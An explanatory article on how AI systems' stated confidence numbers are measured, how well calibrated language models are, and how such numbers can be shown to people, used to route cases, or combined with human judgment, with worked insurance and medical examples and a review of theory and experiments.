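# Showing people an AI's numerical confidence: effects on who does the task and what is decided

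## What an AI's confidence number is and what it can be used for

Many AI systems give an answer along with a number from 0 to 100%, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks an AI assistant whether a policy covers a burst pipe in a house that stood empty for two months. The assistant answers "no" with 65% confidence. The clerk can accept the answer, check the policy wording, or overrule the assistant. If the 65% is accurate, 35 in 100 such answers are wrong, so a check that always finds the right answer is worth making whenever it costs the company less than 35% of what a wrong answer would. A clerk who gets 80% of such questions right unaided, and who thinks the policy does cover the pipe, has some reason to overrule the assistant.

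Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have studied whether people choose better when they see such numbers, and whether an organisation can use the numbers to decide which cases a person should handle. They call the number the AI's *confidence*. A person's *self-confidence* is their matching estimate for their own answer. Experimenters normally record this estimate before the person sees the AI's answer.

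### Calibration and discrimination

An AI is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Its confidence *discriminates* if right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones, even if the numbers are all too high or too low. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the usual measure of each. The measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. An error of zero is perfect. The measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence number than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance,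 and 1 means every right answer got a higher number than every wrong one.

A system can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. A second imaginary model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, eight points too high, and its calibration error is 0.16 (a gap of 5 points on four fifths of the answers and of 60 points on the rest). Yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user who has learned the pattern can accept every answer at 95% and redo every answer at 60%.

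Real systems are less tidy, but one recent case comes close to the second model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then try to resolve them. Its average forecast on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 2 of the 42 problems with forecasts in the fifties and 3 of the 8 with forecasts in the eighties. The overconfidence is clear, but nine successes give only a rough estimate of how well the forecasts rank problems, and forecasting an attempt is a different task from grading a finished answer.

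Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. An engineer can use past answers with known outcomes to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, then adjust each new number with it. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression does it with a staircase. Neither method can rank a right answer above a wrong one that started with higher confidence, so neither fixes poor discrimination. A clerk who sees a single 65% on the screen has no such set of past answers and has to take the number more or less as it is.

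### From a risk score to confidence

In medicine, the number shown is often a *risk score*, which is the chance of an outcome such as cancer, not the chance that the AI's answer is right. For a yes/no outcome, a risk *r* above 50% means the AI's answer is "yes" with confidence *r*, and a risk below 50% means the answer is "no" with confidence 1 − *r*, so confidence calculated this way is never below 50%. For example, a 65% risk becomes "cancer" with 65% confidence, and an 8% risk becomes "no cancer" with 92% confidence.

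The 92% is the AI's confidence that the patient has no cancer, not its confidence that she should be sent home. A clinic may sensibly call back a patient with an 8% risk, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan.

A good risk score can also be a poor confidence number. Suppose an AI assesses 100 patients with cancer and 100 without. It gives a 98% risk of cancer to 95 of the patients with cancer and 5 of the healthy ones, and a 2% risk to everyone else. Its AUROC for telling the sick from the healthy is 0.95. But its confidence in its answer is 98% for every patient, including the ten it gets wrong, so its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. A reader who wants to know when to overrule the AI needs this second AUROC, but papers on medical AI usually report the first.

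### Three ways to get the number

The oldest source of confidence numbers is the model's output probability. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, computes a number for each category and scales the numbers to add up to 100%. The largest serves as its confidence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, they can average the probabilities of its tokens.

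This probability measures how likely the wording is after the text that precedes it, which is related to being right but is not the same thing. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five small open models and four sets of questions, and changed only the text in front of it. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Written reasoning distorts the probability further. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is a very likely next token whether or not the reasoning was sound.

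A language model can also be asked for a percentage. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial systems that hide them, but the replies are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three standard test sets and found that each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave "100" in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and it was right in 85% of those cases. For every model, replies were slightly more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the percentages barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones and were biased towards the model's own mistakes.

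Studies disagree about which of these two sources is better. Steyvers and Peters's 2025 literature review reported that token probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers better than stated percentages do. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that stated percentages are more reliable for models tuned on human feedback. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each team obtained the numbers. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the change in preceding text alone reversed which source had the lower calibration error in 8 of 20 combinations of model and test set.

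The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the matching replies. If 13 of 20 replies agree, the confidence is 65%. This relies on a model giving varied replies when it has no firm basis for an answer, so it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined runs in which students drew 50 replies per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its entries, and in those entries the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The students wrote their own prompts and did not log the exact model version, but agreement also exceeded accuracy in a smaller controlled rerun. Asking a second company's model only partly helps. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models settled on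 the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, but newer models do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off. In all ten comparisons (two model sizes, five test sets), reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the model wrong much less often, so agreement still has some value, but the remaining errors are harder to detect by counting how many answers agree.

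### How well calibrated language models are

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence as a percentage on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. This nine-point gap combines too much confidence on hard questions with too little on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. To vary only the difficulty, the team had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For a range of one year, the models reported 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For twenty years, they reported 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough.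 Models marketed for their reasoning did much better on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

The hard-easy effect matters for reading the best-known public record, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard built on 2,500 expert-level questions. It lists each model's accuracy next to its calibration error, calculated as a root mean square so that large gaps between confidence and accuracy weigh more. In early December 2026 the top entry was 54.8% accurate with an error of 39 points, and the second entry had the lowest error on the board, 20. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal accuracy but errors of 38 and 51. In August 2025 the top entry in the same ranking, then published as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 25.3% accurate with an error of 50, and the lowest error was 34. At the benchmark's launch, errors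 above 80 were common. Part of the improvement must come from accuracy rising toward confidence that was always high. The organisers admitted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly, which makes overconfidence likely, so an error of 39 points there does not predict the error the insurance clerk will meet.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the best models. It tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions, some of which could only be answered by guessing. Models were graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet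 access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, came last at 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it cannot rank models on calibration alone, but a model that scores worse than the random guesser has a serious problem with its percentages.

Confidence numbers are hard to use in practice because their reliability varies. A 90% from one current model can deserve far more trust than a 90% from another model by the same company, and the same model's 90% deserves less trust on a hard question than on an easy one.

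### Display, routing and combination

*Display* means showing the AI's confidence to a person who then makes the decision. In the experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a participant names the city in a photograph, sees the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage beside it, and gives a final answer. Whether display helps depends on the number and on how people interpret it, and they do not always take a stated percentage at face value.

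In *routing*, a rule uses the AI's confidence number to assign each case to the human or the AI, for instance by giving the AI every case above some threshold. Nobody needs to see the number. Papers also call this deferral, triage or hybridisation.

*Combination* merges the person's and the AI's answers, so both must answer every case. Suppose the clerk says "yes" at 70% and the AI says "no" at 65%. If both numbers are calibrated, the two make their errors independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally common beforehand, then the chance of "yes" is 0.70 × 0.35 divided by (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65), or about 56%. If their errors are not independent, this calculation no longer holds, which is one reason calibration alone is not enough to determine a joint decision.

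Routing is the easiest of the three uses to work through, and 200 yes/no cases are enough to illustrate it. The AI reports 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 90 right. It reports 60% confidence on the other 100 and gets 60 right. A human gets 70 right in each group. The last two columns of the table assume that, within each group, the human's errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI's confidence | AI right | Human right | Only the AI right | Only the human right |
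|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (100 cases) | 90 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| 60% (100 cases) | 60 | 70 | 18 | 28 |

The AI alone scores 150 out of 200, or 75%, and the human alone scores 70%. A rule that assigns the first group to the AI and the second to the human scores 90 + 70 = 160, or 80%. This is an example of *complementarity*, which means that the pair is more accurate than the better of the two alone, in this case the AI at 75%.

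The same numbers can also be shown to a person who decides all 200 cases. Following the AI when it is wrong is *over-reliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *under-reliance*. Li and colleagues call these misuse and disuse. Someone who accepts everything over-relies in 50 cases and is right 75% of the time. Someone who reproduces the routing rule, accepting every 90 and using their own judgement on every 60, still accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 18 right ones, but does better than 75% because they also catch 28 wrong answers. The person can't avoid both kinds of mistake entirely without some further way to tell good answers from bad. With one, they could reach 92.5%, the share of cases in which at least one of the two is right.

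Discrimination produces the gain. If the AI had given all 200 cases 75% confidence, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could have raised accuracy above 75%. Calibration affects where the cutoff between AI and human falls. Suppose the AI marks the two groups 99% and 80% but is right as often as before. A threshold tuned on past results, say at 90%, still yields 80% accuracy. But if each case goes to whichever party reports the higher confidence, and the human reports a calibrated 70%, the human never gets a case and accuracy falls back to 75%.

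On real tasks, the room for improvement can be much smaller than in this example. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested threshold rules on questions that both GPT-5-mini and groups of online participants had answered. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Routing questions by these rules raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

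## What two confidence numbers can and cannot settle in theory

The insurance clerk's 70% confidence in "yes" and the AI's 65% confidence in "no" combine to about 56% for "yes" only if the two make their errors independently. If they don't, even perfectly calibrated numbers may not show which of them to believe when they disagree. Finding out requires a record of how both did on the same cases.

### When the evidence is independent

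The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80% is 4 to 1 and 30% is 3 to 7. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that the human's and the AI's evidence is independent given the truth. That is, among cases where the right answer is "yes", knowing the AI's number does not help predict the human's, and the same holds among the "no" cases. The combined odds are then the product of the two separate odds. If the AI is 80% confident in "yes" and the human is 70% confident in "no", and so 30% in "yes", the combined odds of "yes" are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, which is about 63%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum (1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54), so researchers say that the log-odds add.

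If one answer is more common than the other, each party's number already reflects that, and multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing once by the prior odds corrects this. Suppose the policy covers 20% of claims (odds of 1 to 4), and the clerk and the AI each put the chance that a particular claim is covered at 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The product of their odds is 1, and dividing by 1/4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The result is higher than 50% because it combines two pieces of evidence, each strong enough on its own to raise the chance from 20% to 50%.

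The same reasoning works with more than two possible answers, and when the human gives an answer without a number. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which multiplies the AI's probability for each possible answer by how often this human would say what they just said if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the AI gives a lump a 50% chance of being harmless tissue, 30% a cyst and 20% a tumour. The doctor says "cyst", as she does for 10% of harmless lumps, 80% of cysts and 20% of tumours. The products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.04, so the combined probabilities are 15% for harmless tissue, 73% for a cyst and 12% for a tumour.

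If two parties both report 80% for "yes", the log-odds rule combines their numbers into 94%, higher than either. To beat the better of its two inputs in a given case, a combined number must lie outside the range between them. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves this for yes/no questions. If the answer is "yes", for example, the higher input was the better one, and no value between the two can improve on it.

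But the overshoot is justified only if the clerk and the AI relied on separate evidence. If both got their 80% from the same sentence in the policy, the chance is still 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that as the model approaches the best possible predictor, the independence assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less and less calibrated.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) drops the independence assumption and keeps only calibration. In its setup, two or more parties each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". A *collaboration strategy* is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a single "yes" or "no". A strategy is *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party on any set of cases on which the parties are calibrated.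 It is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, with two exceptions. When that party is at exactly 50%, the strategy may give either answer, but it must give the same one every time. When any party is at 0% or 100%, the strategy may do anything.

The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Reliability is a very weak requirement, since a strategy only has to match the worst party, whereas complementarity requires beating the best. Yet averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party all fail to meet it.

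For any given rule, the proof constructs a set of cases where that rule fails. For example, the rule "follow whoever is more confident" chooses the AI's answer over the clerk's when the AI is 80% confident in "yes" and the clerk is 60% confident in "no". The proof constructs 17 claims for this example.

- In 3 claims the right answer is "no", and the two parties give exactly those numbers.
- In 12 claims the right answer is "yes". The AI can't distinguish them from the first 3, so it again gives 80% for "yes". The clerk is certain of "yes".
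- In 2 claims the right answer is "yes". The clerk can't distinguish them from the first 3, so she again gives 60% for "no". The AI is certain of "yes".

The AI and the clerk are both calibrated, because 12 of the AI's 15 claims at "80% yes" are "yes" and 3 of the clerk's 5 claims at "60% no" are "no". The AI gets 14 right and the clerk 15. The rule gets the first 3 claims wrong and the rest right, so it scores 14, the same as the AI and one fewer than the clerk. Swapping the roles gives 17 more claims, on which the rule scores the same as the clerk and one fewer than the AI. Over all 34 claims, the AI and the clerk each score 29 and the rule scores 28.

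The argument applies to any rule that doesn't always follow one party, because such a rule must sometimes overrule each of them. For each party, Peng and colleagues build a set of cases in which overruling that party is a mistake, and then pool the sets. Pooling preserves calibration because, within each set, each party was already right as often as its confidence number indicated.

The exception for certainty allows one safe form of teamwork. One party decides everything, and the other overrides only when its own confidence is 0% or 100%, since a calibrated party that is certain is always right. Confidence of 99% is not enough, because 10 of every 1,000 answers the AI gives at 99% are wrong, and the clerk might disagree with it on exactly those 10. Letting the AI override her would then replace ten right answers with wrong ones and correct none. The loss is at most 1% of such cases, but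 any loss is a failure under the theorem. The exception is of little use for real systems anyway, since Dai and Wang found that a language model that reports 100 is often wrong.

### The same numbers, two different best rules

A larger example shows what calibration leaves out. An insurance company has offices in Leeds and York. Each office has a clerk and an AI and handles 200 claims. Half of the right answers are "yes" in every row of the table below. The two offices see the same confidence numbers and the same agreements and disagreements on the screen, and differ only in who turns out to be right.

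| Answers and confidence | Claims | Who is right in Leeds | Who is right in York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree: clerk at 80%, AI at 60% | 30 | AI in all 30 | Clerk in 20, AI in 10 |
| Disagree: clerk at 60%, AI at 80% | 30 | Clerk in all 30 | AI in 20, clerk in 10 |
| Agree, both at 80% | 120 | Both in all 120 | Both in 100 |
| Agree, both at 60% | 20 | Neither in any | Both in all 20 |

In both offices, each party gives a confidence of 80% on 150 claims and is right on 120 of them, and gives 60% on 50 claims and is right on 30. So all four parties are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 75% of claims.

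In Leeds, following the more confident party is right only on the 120 claims where both are 80% confident, or 60% of all claims. Following the less confident party whenever the two disagree is right on 180, or 90%. In York, the same two rules are right on 80% and 70% of claims, so following the more confident party is better there.

Averaging two parties' probabilities or adding their log-odds is no more accurate than following the more confident party, because all three rules always favour the same answer when the question is yes/no and the prior is even. All three score 60% in Leeds. They would score 78.75% if the two parties had the same calibration and accuracy but made their errors independently, with a coin toss when they disagree with equal confidence.

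No real office will look like Leeds, where two parties who hesitantly agree are always wrong, but ruling that pattern out requires outcomes for both parties on the same claims. Separate files on the clerk and the AI would be the same in both offices, however long they were. A joint file could distinguish the offices quickly. If the less confident party was right in each of the first ten disagreements, the office is almost certainly Leeds, because the chance of that in York is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Real offices would differ by less, so telling them apart would take many more cases.

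The theorem also depends on how success is measured. Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error, which the Brier score averages, a plain average of the probabilities is never worse than the worst party. In Leeds, each party has a Brier score of 0.18, and the average of their probabilities scores a better 0.168 because averaging makes the confident wrong answers less extreme. But turning those averages into yes/no answers gives the right answer only 60% of the time. Averaging is therefore safe for an office that wants a forecast, say to decide how much money to set aside for claims, but not for one that has to accept or reject each claim.

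The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Tossing a coin to choose which party to follow gives the average of their accuracies, so it can't do worse than the less accurate party, but it can't improve on the more accurate one either.

### What the joint record has to contain

Collaboration works in other fields, and Peng and colleagues trace those successes to two conditions. The first is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where many jurors who each tend to be right and who err independently form a majority that is more accurate than any one of them. The second is learning from past data which expert to trust on which cases. An organisation generally can't make its staff and its AI err independently, so learning is the remaining option.

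*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who estimates a quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, with access to an AI's estimate. In the basic model, each estimate is the truth plus bell-shaped noise. The person knows how the two estimates vary together, because asking an AI for forecasts is cheap, but she doesn't know how closely the AI tracks the truth, because running the experiments is expensive. If she did know, any information in the AI's estimate that hers lacks would help her. Since she doesn't, she looks for a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI at every level of AI quality she considers possible, and better at one or more of them.

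She can find one if she is sure that the AI tracks the truth to some minimum degree and that its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors might be positively correlated, a rule that improves on her own estimate throughout that range exists only if

γ < δ × *V*

where γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that she considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *V* is the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. For a poor forecaster with *V* = 0.5, the shared error has to be less than half of δ. For an expert with *V* = 0.1, it has to be less than a tenth. So the better the human, the less she can safely take from an AI that makes similar mistakes. Byun and Wilder describe relying on the AI in this situation as a move towards automation, because what justifies it is the human's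 weakness.

Judging from Byun and Wilder's data, this difficult case seems to be the usual one. On forecasting and social science benchmarks, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting the model differently, for example to focus on factors that others may have missed, reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. They compare the pair only with the human alone, which is an easier test than complementarity.

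Routing also requires the joint record. The ideal rule sends a case to the human when the human's chance of being right exceeds the AI's highest probability for any answer. Nalisnick and colleagues show that whatever assigns the cases must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each party is better. This gets harder as the human's expertise grows, and it becomes impossible when the human relies on information that the system can't observe. If the clerk learned on the phone that a neighbour had checked the empty house every day, a program given only the claim form can't identify this claim as one that should go to her.

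Combining human and AI judgments has a related weakness when the human gives an answer without a confidence number. A clerk who is 55% sure and a clerk who is 99% sure both write "yes". Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a combination based only on that answer generally loses the human's calibration, even when it keeps the AI's. This is a good reason to record people's confidence in their own answers.

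### Human-alignment

A fixed rule can learn to do strange things, such as rejecting any answer on which both parties hesitantly agree, but a person probably won't. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ask what properties the AI's confidence number needs for a sensible person to use it well.

Both numbers give the chance that the answer is "yes", so "no" at 80% becomes 20%. The person's number is *h* and the AI's is *b*. A decision policy is *monotone*, which is what "sensible" means here, if raising either number or both never changes the decision from "yes" to "no". Under such a policy, a doctor who treats a patient when both numbers are 70% would also treat if both were 80% and everything else stayed the same.

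The AI's confidence is perfectly *human-aligned* if the outcome never becomes less likely when both numbers rise or stay the same:

P(yes | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(yes | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

The Leeds office violates this as badly as possible. "Yes" is always correct when the clerk and the AI both put it at 40%, and never correct when both put it at 60%. Every pair of numbers in Leeds determines the correct answer, so someone with the full joint record could get all 200 claims right. The best monotone policy gets 160 right, for example by answering "yes" only when both numbers are 80%.

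Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such failures can occur even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, meaning that higher confidence goes with a higher chance of "yes". Their smallest example needs only six kinds of case. The table below gives numbers for a version in which a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Each cell represents 100 patients and shows the share who would benefit from treatment.

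| Doctor's confidence that treatment helps | AI at 37% | AI at 50% | AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 90% | no patients |
| High | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Each column averages out to the AI's number, so the AI is calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 10%, 50% and 63% of patients benefit at her three levels. But when the AI's confidence is 50% (the middle column), she should treat the patients she is moderately confident about and not the ones she is highly confident about, which no monotone policy does. The best monotone policy makes the right decision for 460 of the 600 patients, and the best policy of any kind does so for 540.

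Calibration permits this because it constrains only averages. Half of all patients at "50%" benefit, but those who benefit can fall anywhere among the doctor's confidence levels. Even if the AI reports the exact probability given everything it can observe, some informative pattern of human confidence can make every monotone policy suboptimal, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things the AI doesn't observe.

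Some monotone policy is always optimal when alignment is perfect. Otherwise, the best monotone policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2.5 × α, where α is the size of the violation and a decision scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This limit can be far above the actual loss. In York, "yes" is always right when both parties are 60% confident in it, but only five times in six when both are 80% confident, so α is 1/6 and the limit is 42 percentage points. The actual loss is zero, because following the more confident party is both monotone and optimal.

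### Measuring and repairing alignment

To measure misalignment, researchers sort past cases into cells by the two confidence numbers, as in the doctor's table. They compare every pair of cells where both numbers in one cell are at least as high as in the other, and check whether the outcome was less frequent in the cell with the higher numbers. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest such drop in frequency, and the *expected alignment error* is the average drop over all the pairs, counting pairs without a drop as zero.

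Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated both on 15,063 recorded predictions by 471 people in the United States. The participants judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records before and after seeing an AI's confidence. At every level of initial confidence, people's final confidence rose with the AI's, which supports the monotonicity assumption. The city photograph task had almost no misalignment, and it was the only one in which people with AI advice distinguished between the two outcomes better than the AI alone.

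That fits the theory, but four tasks can't establish it, and the details fit less well. Misalignment was by far the worst on the census task, with a maximum error of 0.298, yet people with advice almost matched the AI there (an AUROC of 0.799 against the AI's 0.800). On the paintings task the maximum error was only 0.058, but people with advice fell well short of the AI (0.820 against 0.867). The tasks also differed in difficulty and in how good people were at them to begin with, which is why Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez later varied alignment within a single card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025).

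The proposed repair is *multicalibration*, which means calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. One method takes all past cases in which the person's confidence was "high" and sorts them by the AI's number into bins of equal size. It then replaces the AI's number in each bin with the share of those cases that turned out "yes", and repeats this for "medium" and "low". For the doctor's middle column, the AI would now show 90% when her confidence is medium and 10% when it is high. This ensures alignment because if 70% means a 70% chance at every level of her confidence, a higher number can never go with a lower chance.

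This repair needs the doctor's confidence as an input before the AI shows its own, so the number she sees already combines her judgement with the AI's, although it is presented as a display of the AI's confidence. If multicalibration were perfect, she would have no reason to weigh her own confidence again, and a program could compare the number with a cutoff as well as she could. The repair also needs the joint record that Peng and colleagues' theorem requires, with enough past cases to fill every bin at every level of her confidence.

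### Learning a threshold for each level of self-confidence

A person without a joint record can build one by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. Alignment makes this easier by simplifying what the person has to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is to decide "yes" exactly when the AI's number is above a cutoff *b*\*(*h*), which depends on the person's own confidence level *h*.

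The cutoff depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. If they are equally bad, the person should say "yes" whenever "yes" is more likely than not, given both numbers. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the person should order the scan whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. A doctor who already suspects cancer may reach that 10% when the AI's confidence is only 4%, while a doctor who doubts it may not reach it until the AI's confidence is 25%.

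The paper measures the cost of learning by *regret*, the total value a learner loses over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let |*H*| be the number of different confidence levels the person uses, and |*B*| the number of different values the AI can show. Without alignment, every learning method faces some situation in which its expected regret is at least of the order of

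√(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*).

With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of

√(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*).

The limit no longer depends on the number of AI values. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI shows whole percentages from 0 to 100. Without alignment, each of the 404 pairs is a separate question, and experience with "high, 71%" need not help with "high, 72%". With alignment, there are only four cutoffs to find, and every case at "high" helps to locate the cutoff for "high". If √|*H*| stays below a constant times log *T* and the AI's possible values are countable, the limit improves to the order of √(*T* × log *T*) and no longer depends on the number of human levels either.

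Before each decision, the method takes the past cases with the same level of human confidence, calculates how well every possible cutoff would have done on them, and uses the best one. The proof relies on the classical Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far observed frequencies can differ from the true ones at all cutoffs at once. This is why it doesn't matter how many confidence values the AI can show.

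These formulas describe how regret grows but are little use for predicting how long anyone will take to learn. For four levels and 10,000 decisions worth up to 1 point each, the formula with the constants from the proof guarantees a loss of at most about 9,400 of the 10,000 points. After a million decisions, the guaranteed limit is about 11% of the possible points.

Results on recorded data were more encouraging. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran their method and two standard methods that also use alignment on the card-game data and the four tasks from the 2023 paper, shuffling the cases 100 times. On every task except the census one, all three learned with less regret than a method that treats each pair of confidence numbers separately. None of the datasets was perfectly aligned, but the methods need only a weaker condition, that the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's number rises at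 each fixed level of human confidence. The census data did not meet even this condition. Their maximum alignment error was 0.673, compared with 0.298 in the earlier paper, which used fewer bins, so alignment errors are hard to compare between studies that bin differently.

The learners in these replays were algorithms with perfect memories, whereas a clerk may not keep a tally for every cutoff. The analysis also assumes that the right answer becomes known whatever the decision. That holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory culture is back, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Finally, the analysis assumes that the AI and its alignment stay the same, so when a company replaces its model, the old record may no longer apply.

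The no-free-lunch theorem and the human-alignment results cover only yes/no outcomes. The human-alignment results also take the person's reported confidence at face value and treat a decision as a function of the two confidence numbers. This leaves out other responses to disagreement, such as a clerk rereading the policy when she sees that the AI disagrees with her.

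## Experiments that show people the AI's confidence

In a typical display experiment, online workers answer a few dozen questions with an AI's help. Some see only the AI's answer, and others also see its confidence. The researchers compare how often each group follows the AI and how often its members answer correctly. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers on people who decide with AI advice. The tasks include predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested, spotting fake hotel reviews and diagnosing disease.

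### What experimenters vary and measure

In a *sequential* design, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. In a *concurrent* design, the advice is on the screen from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty used the sequential design and four used the concurrent design, so at least two used both. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices.

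In a sequential design, people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, which shows whether the advice changed their answers. Without the first answer, if an insurance clerk sees the AI's "no" and answers "no", researchers can't tell whether she would have done so anyway. But a sequential design is less like ordinary office work, where the clerk doesn't have to decide before seeing the AI's advice.

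The simplest measure of reliance is *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Agreement is high whenever the participant and the AI are both good at the task, so many researchers prefer *switching*, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer. Some also measure *delegation*, where the participant hands a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

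A high switching rate is good only if people switch in the right cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that account for this. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

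Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A clerk may distrust a system but use it because her employer requires it, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what she did.

### The 2020 income experiment

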